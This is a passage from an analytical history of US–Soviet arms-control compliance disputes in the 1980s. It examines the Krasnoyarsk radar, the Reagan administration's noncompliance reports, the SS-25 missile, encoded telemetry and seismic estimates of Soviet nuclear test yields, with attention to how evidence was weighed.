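Defense Department officials thought the site was ideal for managing a missile defense together with the other radars of its type. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, said that such radars "constitute the foundation" of any nationwide system. Twenty senators, including Malcolm Wallop and Gordon Humphrey, gave reasons for this view in a 1988 letter to President Reagan. They wrote that the radar would be about ten times as powerful as each radar in the nationwide system the United States had planned in 1969, that it stood near many important missile bases, and that its location reduced warning time by at least six minutes.

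The first of these arguments does little to distinguish the two readings, because early warning also requires high power, and the legal radars at Pechora and elsewhere were of the same type. The radar's closeness to missile bases is better evidence of missile defense, since a limited defense would protect those bases first. But missile bases also need railways and roads, so a builder looking for convenient transport might well end up near some. The lost minutes were evidence against early warning. The Pentagon and the Federation of American Scientists both recognized that Krasnoyarsk was a bad place for an early-warning radar, and both rejected permafrost and cost as the reason for building there, but they reached opposite conclusions about Soviet good faith.

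There was also evidence that the radar was not meant for battle management. Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, told Congress that such radars were vulnerable to direct attack and might malfunction when nuclear explosions disturbed the atmosphere. *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (Gordon, 1986) reported that Gates also said analysts disagreed about how suitable the radars were for missile defense. Skeptics pointed out that the Soviets had not hardened the buildings against attack and had placed no interceptors nearby.

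The wavelengths that Podvig later published are also evidence against a battle-management role. Radars of the Krasnoyarsk type used wavelengths of 1.5 to 2 meters, while those of the Moscow ABM system used about 10 cm or less. The width of a radar beam, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. At a wavelength of 2 meters, an 86-meter antenna produces a beam about 1.3 degrees wide (2/86 radians), or 23 km across at a range of 1,000 km. At 10 cm, an antenna of the same size would produce a beam just over 1 km across at that range. Operators can locate a target more precisely than the width of the beam, but Krasnoyarsk was still better suited to directing other radars toward a target than to guiding interceptors.

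Administration officials replied that the radar could pass its data to smaller radars near interceptors, and that the Soviets could add the interceptors and the hardening later. The point about interceptors was reasonable, because the treaty was based on the assumption that a state preparing a nationwide defense would build the large radars first. The absence of interceptors in 1985 was therefore only slight evidence of innocence. But if the missing parts were weak evidence either way, the case for battle management had to rest on the parts that were there, and those fitted early warning at least as well.

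British intelligence examined American data and sent Washington a preliminary report in January 1985. According to Gelb, it called battle management "unlikely" and space tracking "plausible". Some American experts also thought that the Soviet explanation could not be ruled out, though both they and the British considered early warning the most likely purpose. Britain had reason to take the danger seriously, because a Soviet nationwide defense would have threatened its own small missile force. But the treaty protected that force, so Britain also had reason not to help discredit the treaty.

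Kenneth Adelman, head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told Gelb that senior officials across agencies were "unanimous" that the radar was a violation but that experts differed over battle management. The same division remained in late 1988. In his *Report to the President on Responses to Soviet ABM Treaty Violations*, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci wrote that all US intelligence agencies agreed that the nine new Soviet radars had the technical potential to support a widespread missile defense, but disagreed over whether Moscow would deploy one that relied on them. The Defense Intelligence Agency thought all nine were suitable. But eight of the nine were legal, so their shared potential could not explain why the Soviets had put the other one in an illegal place.

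### The congressional visit

In early September 1987 the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov brought three members of the House of Representatives, along with American scientists and journalists, to see the radar. Hoffman reports that the visitors took more than 1,000 photographs and an hour of video without anyone trying to stop them. They found poor workmanship in half-finished buildings. The congressmen concluded that the radar was poorly suited to battle management or space tracking, and that the Soviets intended it for early warning.

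The visitors got the radar's purpose right, although the empty shells could show them only the quality of the construction, not the electronics the Soviets planned to install. They also argued that the radar was not yet a violation so early in construction, repeating the Soviet mistake of thinking that a radar had to work before it could be one. That month, the Los Angeles Times editorial *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* doubted that Americans had learned much from the shoddy work and found the invitation more interesting. It suggested that the invitation was perhaps a way to acknowledge a mistake without saying so.

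### From "almost certainly" to "may be preparing"

Reagan's reports to Congress on Soviet compliance, which covered many other alleged violations, described the radar in increasingly strong terms. Koch and colleagues trace the changes:

| Report | Finding |
|---|---|
| January 1984 | The radar "almost certainly" violates the treaty. |
| February 1985 | It is a violation, and Soviet ABM-related actions as a whole suggest that Moscow "may be preparing" a nationwide defense. |
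| December 1985 | The radar itself is now named among the signs of such a defense and is "menacing" in that context. |
| December 1988 | It is "a significant violation of a central element" of the treaty. |

The administration was justified in dropping "almost certainly" because construction continued and the space-tracking explanation looked no better than before. The charge that Moscow might be preparing a nationwide defense was different because it concerned what the Soviets would do next. It rested on the radar together with other activities, including simultaneous tests of air-defense and ABM equipment, better air-defense missiles, ABM systems that might be mobile, and launchers that might reload quickly. In February 1985 the administration called the evidence on mobility ambiguous and the evidence on simultaneous testing insufficient for a full assessment.

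Weak evidence can add up. Five independent items, each 1.5 times as likely if Moscow was preparing a nationwide defense than if it was not, would together multiply the odds of such preparation by about 7.6 (1.5⁵). But merely improving Soviet air defenses and the ABM system allowed around Moscow would have produced many of the same signs, so the true ratios may have been closer to 1. Officials also had to judge each item separately. If they found the other activities suspicious partly because of the radar, they could not validly count those activities as further evidence against it.

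The phrase "may be preparing" also covered a wide range of probabilities. Lawrence Gershwin, the CIA's national intelligence officer for strategic programs, was more careful in his June 1985 testimony. He said data from the radar could feed an ABM system, but this did not necessarily mean the Soviets intended to have a nationwide one.

The administration had a policy reason to prefer the stronger reading. In March 1983 Reagan had announced the research program that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which aimed to develop a defense against Soviet missiles and eventually conflicted with the ABM Treaty's limits. American officials toured allied capitals to build support for SDI and opposition to Soviet violations in the same briefings. According to Koch and colleagues, the NATO allies agreed that Krasnoyarsk was an illegal early-warning radar but seemed unimpressed by the arguments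 about a nationwide defense. American officials may have been sincere, but their policy and their suspicion favored the same conclusion, a pattern that Jervis recommended treating with caution.

### What Soviet officials knew

The best evidence of Soviet thinking comes from the Hoover Institution's collection of papers from Vitaly Katayev, deputy head of the Communist Party Central Committee's defense department. On 24 December 1986, Katayev wrote a reference note for his superiors about a speech in which Gates had called the radar a violation. Katayev (1986) admitted that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty because its antenna faced inward, and said its purpose was to cover the northeastern missile direction. He added that the Americans had received numerous explanations about space, without endorsing them. The note is much stronger evidence than any public statement because it was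 internal and conceded an opponent's point. Nineteen months later, Soviet negotiator Karpov was still telling reporters that the radar was for tracking "space objects", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*.

According to two former Soviet arms control experts, Aleksandr Savelyev and Nikolay Detinov, the planners first considered Norilsk, in the Arctic, where an early-warning radar would have been legal. But the site stood on permafrost and lacked the roads and railways needed for construction. Building at Krasnoyarsk was cheaper and easier. In a passage quoted in Michael Krepon's Arms Control Wonk article *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), Savelyev and Detinov wrote that the balance was "tipped decisively" by Defense Minister Dmitri Ustinov and the General Staff, and that the economic argument determined the choice. The government approved the plan in 1979,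 as part of a wider program of new early-warning radars.

By these accounts, Soviet leaders knew the site would break the treaty, but they expected the Americans to find the radar quickly and treat it as a minor technical breach. Savelyev and Detinov claimed that nobody could have imagined the political trouble that followed.

The former officials' explanation, that Moscow wanted to save money, is credible even though they have an obvious reason to prefer it to one about preparing for nuclear war. In giving it, they admitted a deliberate violation, which someone inventing an excuse would have wanted to avoid. Their explanation also matches what Katayev wrote in private and what CIA analysts had worked out from the outside by 1986. Koch and colleagues, however, think Moscow may also have wanted a foundation for a nationwide defense, and they doubt that anyone will ever know the exact reasons.

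Other documents in the Katayev collection give that possibility some support. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* reports that in July 1985 the Soviet leadership approved research on a multi-layered missile defense. The research included work on systems to protect Moscow and other important centers, some of it dating from 1978, and on a mobile or relocatable system that designers hoped to have ready by 1992. Deploying such systems widely would have broken the treaty, but the leaders did not commit to deploying anything. They wanted to have the technology by 1995 in case they needed it, and after 1987 much of the work slowed or stopped. American officials were right that the Soviets were keeping open the option of a larger defense, but nothing in Podvig's account connects the choice of Krasnoyarsk to that option.

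### Thule and Fylingdales

From October 1985, Soviet negotiators offered to stop building at Krasnoyarsk if the United States stopped installing phased-array radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England. The treaty confined new early-warning radars to the edge of a state's own territory, and neither site is on US territory. Washington replied that it had operated early-warning radars at both sites before 1972 and was only modernizing them.

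This was a legal ambiguity, because the rule applied to radars deployed "in the future". The Soviets could argue that a newly designed phased array was a new radar even if it replaced an old one, and the Americans could argue that it was not. Neither interpretation would have made Krasnoyarsk legal. The proposed trade suggests that Moscow was using the complaint at least partly to bargain. Buchheim had seen Soviet delegates do something similar, raising American conduct whenever their own came up too often.

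In *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, Zaikov, Chebrikov, Shevardnadze and colleagues (1987) privately advised the Soviet leadership on 21 November to keep pressing for a deal over Thule and Fylingdales. As a last resort, they proposed dismantling the equipment at Krasnoyarsk if the United States and the Soviet Union both promised to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years. They denied that the Soviet Union was building a foundation for a nationwide defense. The denial deserves some weight because they were writing for colleagues rather than the public. But they were also drafting a negotiating position, and they did not admit even the violation that Katayev had acknowledged a year earlier.

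The Soviets also complained that the new American radars had characteristics similar to those of ABM radars. Pentagon officials were saying much the same about Krasnoyarsk. Each government inferred a threat from the capabilities of the other's radar but explained its own by its purpose, as both had done over the covers on submarines and silos in the 1970s.

### The admission

In October 1987 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, told Secretary of State Shultz that he would halt construction of the radar for a year. Shultz answered that the United States would accept only dismantlement. By the summer of 1988 American officials were divided over whether to declare the radar a "material breach", a violation serious enough to entitle the other side to suspend all or part of a treaty. The Los Angeles Times reported that three of the five participants in a White House meeting favored the declaration: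 Carlucci and the heads of the CIA and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

A briefing paper for that meeting shows that everyone in the debate was by then close to certain that the Soviets had violated the treaty. Colin Powell, then Reagan's national security adviser, sent the paper to the president with his memorandum *Handling the Krasnoyarsk Radar Issue* (Powell, 1988). The two sides disagreed about what an accusation would achieve. In O'Neill's model, this is a disagreement about the threshold for acting. Supporters of declaring a material breach thought that holding back would teach Moscow that Washington was not serious. Some opponents agreed that the radar was a material breach but saw no use in declaring one, because no agency had proposed suspending any part of the treaty. They feared that a declaration without action would look weak, and that Congress might respond by restricting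 SDI. Reagan put off the declaration, but the United States told the Soviets that it would sign no new treaty on long-range nuclear arms while the radar stood.

Gorbachev gave way in September 1989. His foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told Secretary of State James Baker that Krasnoyarsk was an early-warning radar, that the Soviets had put it there for convenience and to save money, and that they would take it down without conditions. In October Shevardnadze told the Soviet legislature that the radar was a clear violation and that the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth. Hoffman calls this dubious, since Shevardnadze had signed the 1987 memorandum. Koch and colleagues add that the Politburo had approved the site and that Shevardnadze's predecessor, Andrei Gromyko, had reportedly known all about it.

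### How much of each reading survived

The suspicious reading was right that the Soviet Union had knowingly broken the treaty and lied about it for years. The radar was built in the open, which had seemed to be evidence against a deliberate violation. The Heritage Foundation had thought it implausible that Moscow would put illegal missiles in 150 silos that satellites were sure to see, and Pike and Rich made a similar argument about Krasnoyarsk. This reasoning was correct about the silos but wrong about the radar, because Soviet leaders expected the Americans to see the radar and let it pass.

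That expectation lends some support to the deterrence model. It also exposes a weakness in Graybeal's view that the risk of discovery would help keep the Soviets from breaking clear rules, because discovery does little to deter a government that expects no consequences. But the evidence best supports convenience as the motive, rather than a test of American resolve or a plan for a nationwide defense. Neither the spiral model nor the deterrence model does much to explain a government that breaks a rule because obeying it would be expensive.

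People who doubted the battle-management charge were mostly right about the radar's purpose, though some of them had accepted a false Soviet explanation or invented a better one for Moscow. Others doubted the charge but still considered the radar a violation. Krepon lists several prominent supporters of arms control who publicly called it one, including Gerard Smith, who had led the American delegation in the first SALT talks, and Paul Warnke, who had negotiated for Carter.

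It is harder to say whether American firmness produced the result. Koch and colleagues credit it, together with Gorbachev's wish for better relations and new treaties. Washington refused every partial solution for six years, but it also signed a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in December 1987, nine months after Reagan had called compliance with past agreements an essential condition for new ones. Gorbachev gave in, but he was not one of the leaders who had approved the site, so the case cannot show how Ustinov's generation would have responded to the same pressure.

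## The Reagan administration's compliance reports and Soviet test yields, 1984 to 1990

On 23 January 1984, President Reagan sent Congress the first of a series of reports on Soviet compliance. The report contained seven charges, including one about the Krasnoyarsk radar. The administration was surer of some charges than others. In a fact sheet published by the Reagan Library (1984), it called three of them plain violations: Soviet involvement with toxin and germ weapons, inadequate notice of a military exercise in 1981, and the encoding of missile test data. It said the radar was "almost certainly" a violation. The other three charges concerned a new missile, an older missile banned by SALT II, and the size of underground nuclear tests. The administration called these violations probable or likely, and admitted in each case that the evidence was ambiguous.

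### From a list to a pattern

The fact sheet also described "an expanding pattern of Soviet violations or possible violations". In December 1985 Reagan told Congress that there was "a pattern of Soviet noncompliance". By February 1987 he was writing of "the continuing pattern of Soviet violations" in *National Security Decision Directive 260*, which the State Department has since published. The word "possible" was gone, although the finding on nuclear tests was still only "likely".

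Congress had ordered the 1984 report largely because of pressure from three conservative Republican senators, James McClure, Steven Symms and Jesse Helms, according to Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating* (1984). In October 1984 the senators also secured the release of a harsher report from an outside advisory committee, which counted 17 "material breaches" and ten suspected ones. The Arms Control Association, a private group in Washington, dismissed these as "largely stale claims", according to Time's *A report on arms infractions*. Reagan had held the committee's report for ten months and did not endorse it. A White House official told Time that the administration could not embrace it "even if we believed it", because that would kill arms control. He was describing a high threshold for accusing the Soviets of cheating, however likely it was that they had cheated.

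The charge about the older missile, the SS-16, was one of the weaker items on the list. SALT II forbade its deployment, and the administration now found a "probable violation" at the Plesetsk test range, where the Soviets kept some in storage. But in 1982 Richard Perle of the Defense Department had said that this claim "goes beyond the evidence available to us". In March 1983 the department told McClure in writing that it did not believe the missiles were operational there. Pike and Rich, who analyzed the report for the Federation of American Scientists, knew of no new evidence since then. They said the administration could have listed dozens of equally ambiguous issues.

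### When weak evidence adds up

A case built from doubtful items can still be sound. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that Moscow breaks agreements whenever it suits. She then learns of four doubtful acts, each twice as likely if Moscow behaves that way as if it does not. One such act would raise her estimate only to 33%. But if the four are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply to 16 (2⁴), which raises her odds from 1/4 to 4/1, or 80%.

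Now suppose only the first act is real evidence. The other three are equally likely either way, but the first makes her suspicious of them, so she gives each a ratio of 2 as well. She still arrives at 80%, when she should have stopped at 33%. Her list looks the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from its length which she has done.

Several items can also depend on one measurement. If analysts used the same faulty formula for ten explosions that all seem too large, the ten results should not count as separate pieces of evidence. A long list may only show that analysts examined many activities. If they examined 200 Soviet activities, and 3% of innocent activities look suspicious, about six would look suspicious even if the Soviet Union complied fully.

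The Reagan administration argued in 1984 that known Soviet violations create suspicion of undetected ones. That suspicion should affect how likely an analyst considers the next charge before examining the evidence, but it should not count as evidence for the charge.

Directive 260 broke this rule in its findings on missile defense. Besides Krasnoyarsk, it listed four Soviet activities that might breach the ABM Treaty, and it called the evidence "ambiguous" for two of them and insufficient for the other two. All five findings concluded, in nearly the same words, that the activity "and other" ABM-related activities suggested that Moscow might be preparing a nationwide defense. A sixth finding combined the five and reached the same conclusion. Because each of the five already relied on the others, the sixth counted the same activities more than once.

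In August 1987 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency circulated draft answers to questions from Helms, under a covering memorandum by Staples (1987), *Response to Senator Helms' Soviet ABM Compliance Questions*. The draft put the chance that the Soviets would begin a widespread ABM deployment in the late 1980s or early 1990s at roughly 10%. This does not contradict the directive, since the Soviets could prepare for a deployment without beginning one, but few readers of "may be preparing" would have guessed so low a figure. The draft also quoted the 1987 compliance report's acknowledgment about the SA-12, a new air-defense missile: "Different assumptions about the system lead to different views."

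### The 1987 exchange

Reagan sent that report to Congress on 10 March 1987 with a letter, *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report on Soviet Noncompliance*. Two days later the Arms Control Association answered it point by point, and its magazine carried Bunn and Rubin (1987), *Analysis of the Administration's Report on Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements*. O'Neill compared the two sides' documents and sorted the twelve charges by what the Americans were disagreeing about:

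| Kind of dispute | Charges |
|---|---|
| Factual | Whether new ABM systems were mobile; the size of nuclear tests; whether the Soviets had dismantled certain Bear bombers; yellow rain in Cambodia; chemical weapons in Afghanistan; the Sverdlovsk outbreak |
| Legal | Whether a ban on "rapid" reloading covered a new ABM system; whether encoding test data "impedes" verification |
| Both | The SS-25 missile; whether the SA-12 had ABM "potential" |
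| Neither | The Krasnoyarsk radar, which both sides called a violation; operating air-defense and ABM equipment together, which turned on the terms of a secret US-Soviet understanding |

Half of the charges concerned questions of fact. Later evidence vindicated the administration on one of these, Sverdlovsk, but undermined most of its case on another, yellow rain. The categories also overlap more than the table shows. For instance, the size of nuclear tests was a factual question, but the two governments had agreed to overlook one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, so a reading just over the limit also raised a legal question.

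Moscow's countercharges also mixed disputes over fact and law. The Soviet press accused the United States of supplying nuclear materials to Israel and of stretching the word "modernization" to cover its new radars in Greenland and England. O'Neill thought many items on both governments' lists were rhetorical.

### The SS-25: a new missile or an old one

SALT II let each side test and deploy one new type of light ICBM. The Soviets chose the SS-24, which carried ten warheads, and began testing it in October 1982. On 8 February 1983 they launched a second missile, the single-warhead SS-25, which they said was a modernized SS-13, a little-used missile from the 1960s. That would be legal if the SS-25 had the same number of stages and the same kind of propellant as the SS-13, and its length, diameter, launch-weight and throw-weight were within 5% of the older missile's. Throw-weight is the weight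 a missile can send toward its target, including the warhead and the equipment that aims it.

Both missiles had three stages and burned solid fuel. American officials believed that the SS-25 had a much greater throw-weight than the SS-13. The Soviets replied that the Americans had the wrong figure for the SS-13. This was possible, because according to Pike and Rich the United States had never obtained complete data on the older missile, which the Soviets had tested when American surveillance was poorer. Under a 5% rule, an error in the older figure could make a legal missile look like a violation. If the SS-13's true throw-weight was 15% above the American estimate, a new missile that seemed 20% over the old one would be only about 4% over (1.20/1.15).

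The suspicious reading was still the more natural one. It would be surprising if a missile from the early 1980s matched one from the mid-1960s so closely on four measurements, and Pike and Rich expected significant differences. But they also suspected that Soviet negotiators had planned to use the SS-13 as a loophole. If so, the designers would have tried to stay within the 5% limits, making a close match less surprising. American negotiators had left this loophole open, as they had with the SS-19. They could have specified which old missiles the Soviets were allowed to modernize.

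The administration had a second argument in case the first failed. If the SS-25 was only a modified SS-13, it came under another rule, which required the reentry vehicle (the part that carries the warhead back through the atmosphere) to weigh at least half the throw-weight. The rule was meant to stop either side from quickly adding warheads to single-warhead missiles. The administration relied on the only test for which it had data, and US intelligence reportedly put the SS-25's reentry vehicle at 40 to 50% of the throw-weight. The Soviets said the figure was above 50% and implied that they had flown a lighter instrument package in place of the real vehicle.

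This argument was logically sound, since it applied to the SS-25 whichever type of missile it was. But the two charges were not independent, because both depended on the American estimate of the SS-25's throw-weight. If that estimate was too high, the missile would wrongly seem both too different from the SS-13 and too large for its reentry vehicle.

The military danger of the SS-25 carrying a second warhead was small. If one reentry vehicle took up 45% of the missile's throw-weight, two would take up 90%, leaving 10% for the guidance system and the device that releases the warheads. On most missiles, these took up about half the throw-weight. In 1984 the administration had called the evidence that the SS-25 was a new type "somewhat ambiguous". Three years later, in Directive 260, Reagan treated the violation as established.

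### Encoded test data

Missiles under test send back data by radio on 40 to 60 channels. Each superpower listened to the other's signals, known as telemetry, and used them to work out features such as throw-weight. The CIA had wanted SALT II to ban all encoding of telemetry, but the Carter administration accepted a narrower ban, partly because the United States encoded some of its own. The treaty allowed each side to encode its signals except when doing so "impedes verification", but did not define which channels verification required.

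Since 1981 the Soviets had reportedly encoded between 30% and 98% of the telemetry from their new missiles, including the SS-25. They denied that this impeded verification. According to officials who spoke privately, the Soviets also offered to discuss the matter if the United States would name the channels it needed. Washington answered that the Soviets already knew which channels those were. It was also reluctant to reveal what its listening posts could pick up.

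The rule was hard to apply because whether encoding missile test signals impeded verification depended on what the Americans could learn by other means. The Americans would have had to disclose what they could learn to prove the charge, and the Soviets could not be sure they were complying unless they knew it. A compliant government also had a reason to encode the signals, since they showed how accurate its missiles were.

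But the Soviets had received a fairly specific warning. They had heavily encoded the data from two 1978 tests of another missile, the SS-18, on 29 July and 21 December. Their ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, then accepted an American note stating that encoding had impeded verification both times. This made an innocent misunderstanding less likely, and Pike and Rich, who doubted most of the administration's charges of Soviet violations, thought it was "probably justified" in making this one. Their main objection was that the administration had hardly pressed the Soviets on the issue before late 1983, reportedly because it feared legitimizing a treaty it disliked.

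### One signal, two yields

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Both governments said they had kept to the limit since 1976, although the US Senate had not approved the treaty. From 1984 the Reagan administration charged that a number of Soviet tests had probably exceeded the limit. This was the most purely technical of the factual disputes, and it depended almost entirely on one correction to a formula.

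An underground explosion sends out P waves, which travel through the Earth much as sound travels through air. Distant seismic stations record them and average the results into a magnitude, written m_b. The scale is logarithmic, so one more unit means a wave ten times as large. To turn a magnitude into an explosive yield, analysts need past explosions whose yields they know, and most of theirs had taken place in Nevada. In *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, Evernden and Marsh (1987) gave this formula for large Nevada explosions, with the yield Y in kilotons:

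log₁₀ Y = 1.25 m_b − 4.95

The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs P waves. The main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies on older and more stable ground that lets them through. The same bomb therefore produces a larger signal from Kazakhstan than from Nevada. Evernden and Marsh put the difference, which seismologists call the bias, at 0.45 magnitude units. Subtracting it from the magnitude before using the Nevada formula gives one for Semipalatinsk:

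log₁₀ Y = 1.25 (m_b − 0.45) − 4.95 = 1.25 m_b − 5.51

For a Soviet explosion with a magnitude of 6.1, the Nevada formula gives log₁₀ Y = 7.625 − 4.95 = 2.675, or 473 kilotons, more than three times the limit. The Semipalatinsk formula gives 7.625 − 5.51 = 2.115, or 130 kilotons, which is within the limit. The table shows how much the correction changes the estimated yield at this magnitude and at 6.2, the highest that the Soviets reached at the site after 1976.

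| Correction for bias | Yield at magnitude 6.1 | Yield at magnitude 6.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 473 kilotons | 631 kilotons |
| 0.20 (official US value from 1977) | 266 | 355 |
| 0.35 | 173 | 230 |
| 0.45 | 130 | 173 |

There was plenty of evidence for a large correction. In 1965 the United States had exploded an 80-kiloton device on an Alaskan island, and a formula based on Nevada put it at 300 kilotons. That overestimate, by a factor of 3.75, corresponds to a bias of about 0.46. Surface waves, which stay near the top of the Earth and are little affected by the hot rock below, gave yields for Soviet tests a third to a quarter as large as the uncorrected P-wave formula did. A third method used the time that P waves took to reach a Soviet station at Semipalatinsk, since rock that slows the waves also weakens them. It gave a bias of 0.45, with an error of 0.02.

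Evernden and Marsh also checked the correction against CIA estimates of Soviet warhead yields. The CIA had estimated, without relying on seismology, that the warheads on missiles the Soviets deployed in the mid-1970s had yields of 300 to 600 kilotons. With the official correction, few Soviet tests appeared to fall in that range, but five appeared to have yields of 600 to 800 kilotons, which matched no known warhead. A correction of 0.35 lowered those five to 400 to 500 kilotons. If the official correction was right, either the CIA was wrong about the warheads or the Soviets had deployed them without testing them at full power.

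As further but weaker support, they showed that with a correction of about 0.45, the early Soviet tests had much the same range of sizes as early American ones. This inference assumes that Soviet designers developed their bombs as Americans did, which is plausible given the physics of the bomb but not certain.

There was very strong evidence that no Soviet test had reached two or three times the limit, but weaker evidence that none had slightly exceeded it. Even with their own preferred correction, Evernden and Marsh found that the five largest tests averaged about 175 kilotons, 25 over the limit. They suggested that local rock or small errors in the formula would probably explain the excess, and pointed out that it would give the Soviets no technical advantage. The lack of advantage is a good reason to doubt deliberate cheating, but nobody had yet confirmed the suggested explanations.

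### Half a correction

The official value of 0.20 was a compromise. When the limit took effect in 1976, the Air Force office that monitored nuclear tests began to report Soviet yields well above 150 kilotons, and the Carter administration protested privately. In 1977 the office's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the yield estimates needed a correction for bias. According to *The Politics of Verification: Limiting the Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the panel recommended a correction about half as large as the data suggested because it wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test.

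The panel built this caution into its measurements, when it belonged in the threshold for acting on them. Officials who later treated the yields as best estimates, and were also inclined to err on the side of suspicion, applied the same caution twice. The panel used one correction for every estimate, so its caution raised all of them. A study by the Pentagon's research agency, using a correction that officials had by then raised by half, still found nine Soviet tests above the limit between 1976 and 1981, one of them just over 300 kilotons.

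Some critics of the treaty saw the correction as a way to excuse the Soviets. In *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, the Heritage Foundation wrote that the Carter administration had introduced the correction rather than confront Moscow, and that within a year Soviet tests were again at about twice the limit. Other critics suspected that the Soviets had learned of the change and taken advantage of it. But the seismologist Evernden and a colleague had published evidence of the bias in 1971, three years before the two governments signed the treaty.

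The foundation was right that the tests had grown. They took place at the same site, so comparing them required no correction. The largest went from magnitude 5.8 just after the treaty took effect to 6.2 a few years later, roughly tripling the yield. But the actual yields depend on the correction. With a correction of 0.45, the largest yield rose from about 55 kilotons, well under the limit, to about 173, around the limit. Pike and Rich reported an innocent explanation from Evernden and the seismologist Lynn Sykes. The Soviets had held their biggest tests on an Arctic island before the treaty. After moving them to Kazakhstan, they may have increased the size in steps to see how badly the ground shook in the nearby city of Semipalatinsk. A fuller chart than the Pentagon's did show the increase coming in at least three steps between 1976 and 1979, rather than in one jump when the American method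 changed.

Opinion on the yields did not divide neatly between hawks and doves. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designed American nuclear weapons, concluded that there was no evidence of Soviet cheating, and its director repeated this to Congress in 1985.

### A new method and an old finding

In early 1986 the CIA adopted a larger correction, which lowered its estimates of Soviet yields. The change was partly secret. That May, Paul Richards, a geophysicist at Columbia University, told a House subcommittee that the government had recently revised its position. Censors cut so much from his testimony that Evernden and Marsh had to guess at some of the words.

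The Reagan administration maintained its charge of Soviet testing violations while it reviewed the method behind that charge. In March 1986 Reagan repeated that a number of Soviet tests were "likely violations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Offers New Plan on A-Tests*. Eleven months later, in Directive 260, he acknowledged that the government was reviewing how it estimated yields but wrote that, for the present, "that finding stands". The finding depended on those estimates, so the review was a reason to suspend it.

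Some officials defended the charge by citing the uncertainty in seismic yield estimates. At the time this was a factor of two, meaning that 95% of readings for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. In 1987 Robert Barker of the Defense Department told senators that a test the United States estimated at 150 kilotons might be as large as 300. Van der Vink and Paine objected that a 300-kiloton test had less than 1 chance in 40 of reading as 150 or below. For two such tests with independent errors, the chance would be less than 1 in 1,600, and the Soviets could not have planned a testing program around those odds. Barker also confused the probability of a reading given the yield with the probability of a yield given the reading. Calculating the second from the first requires a prior probability for each possible yield.

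William Burns, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, went further in June 1988. Asked why he thought violations likely, he said the United States called them likely because it could not yet verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt. But measurements that uncertain could not show cheating either. They were about equally likely whether or not the Soviets were complying, so Burns was in effect reporting his prior belief. A month earlier, the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, had concluded from statistical studies that the Soviets were observing a limit consistent with the treaty. The Federation of American Scientists reproduces the passage.

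The treaty required each side, once both had ratified it, to give the other the yields of two past tests from each distinct testing area. Those yields would have let the Americans work out the bias directly. But the administration refused to ratify until the Soviets accepted stricter verification, so it went without data that might have settled its complaint. The two sides did not exchange the yields until June 1988.

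Reagan wanted a different method, called CORRTEX. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten meters from the bomb, and the shock wave crushes it from the bottom up. The faster the cable shortens, the more powerful the explosion. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each government let the other's scientists measure a nuclear test on its own territory. At the Nevada test, CORRTEX reportedly gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, above the limit. The State Department said the explosion conformed to the treaty. The Soviets agreed, having estimated the yield at 140 kilotons from their distant seismic stations.

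Both were probably right. The administration claimed that CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3, so a 140-kiloton explosion could read anywhere from 108 to 182 kilotons, and some tests near the limit were bound to read above it. American officials understood this at once when the bomb was their own, because they knew what they had built, but they had treated high readings from Soviet tests as likely violations.

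The experiment also gave Washington a yield measured at the Soviet site, which the US government refused to publish even though Moscow had reportedly agreed. In 1989 a Soviet journal listed the yields of many past tests. A station in Norway had recorded suitable seismic waves from four of them, and all four readings matched the stated yields to within 30%. In President George H. W. Bush's first compliance report, in February 1990, officials no longer called the violations "likely" and wrote only that "past evidence suggested" that some tests had exceeded the limit. Bush and Gorbachev signed new verification rules for the treaty that June, and the Senate unanimously approved the treaty in September.

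Van der Vink and Paine believed that the whole dispute had been a way to put off a complete ban on testing. They quoted Frank Gaffney, who had recently left the Pentagon, as writing that some officials saw CORRTEX's limitations as virtues, because work on a method that could not detect secret tests took time away from work on a ban. His account is good evidence of why some officials preferred CORRTEX, but weaker evidence about the charge of cheating, which began with the cautious choice of 1977, when Carter was president and wanted a complete ban.

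### Leaving SALT II and signing the INF Treaty

On 27 May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would no longer observe the SALT II limits. In Directive 260 he called the pattern of Soviet noncompliance his "primary reason", and also cited the continuing Soviet buildup and Moscow's conduct in the arms talks. The change took practical effect on 28 November, when the Air Force deployed its 131st bomber equipped for cruise missiles.

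Reagan had other reasons to leave SALT II. He had campaigned against it as "fatally flawed", and it would have expired at the end of 1985 even if the Senate had approved it. Its limits were starting to constrain American forces. *Time* calculated in late 1984 that a new submarine, the *Alaska*, would bring the United States to 1,214 launchers for multiple-warhead missiles, above the treaty's limit of 1,200. Reagan still kept to the limits in June 1985, to give the Soviets more time to correct their conduct. The charges gave him a public justification for leaving, but it is hard to tell whether he would have stayed without them.

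The compliance reports did not stop Reagan from reaching a new agreement. In September 1987 the two governments agreed in principle to ban intermediate-range missiles, and that December he and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The Krasnoyarsk radar was still standing when they signed, and six months later Burns testified that the Soviets were probably exceeding the test limit. A complete ban avoided some of the old arguments because it required no 5% rule or yield formula, but it led to new ones. By 1990, O'Neill notes, American sources were worried that the number of missiles the Soviets had declared did not match the CIA's production records.

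## Whether beliefs about Soviet intent explain the disagreements

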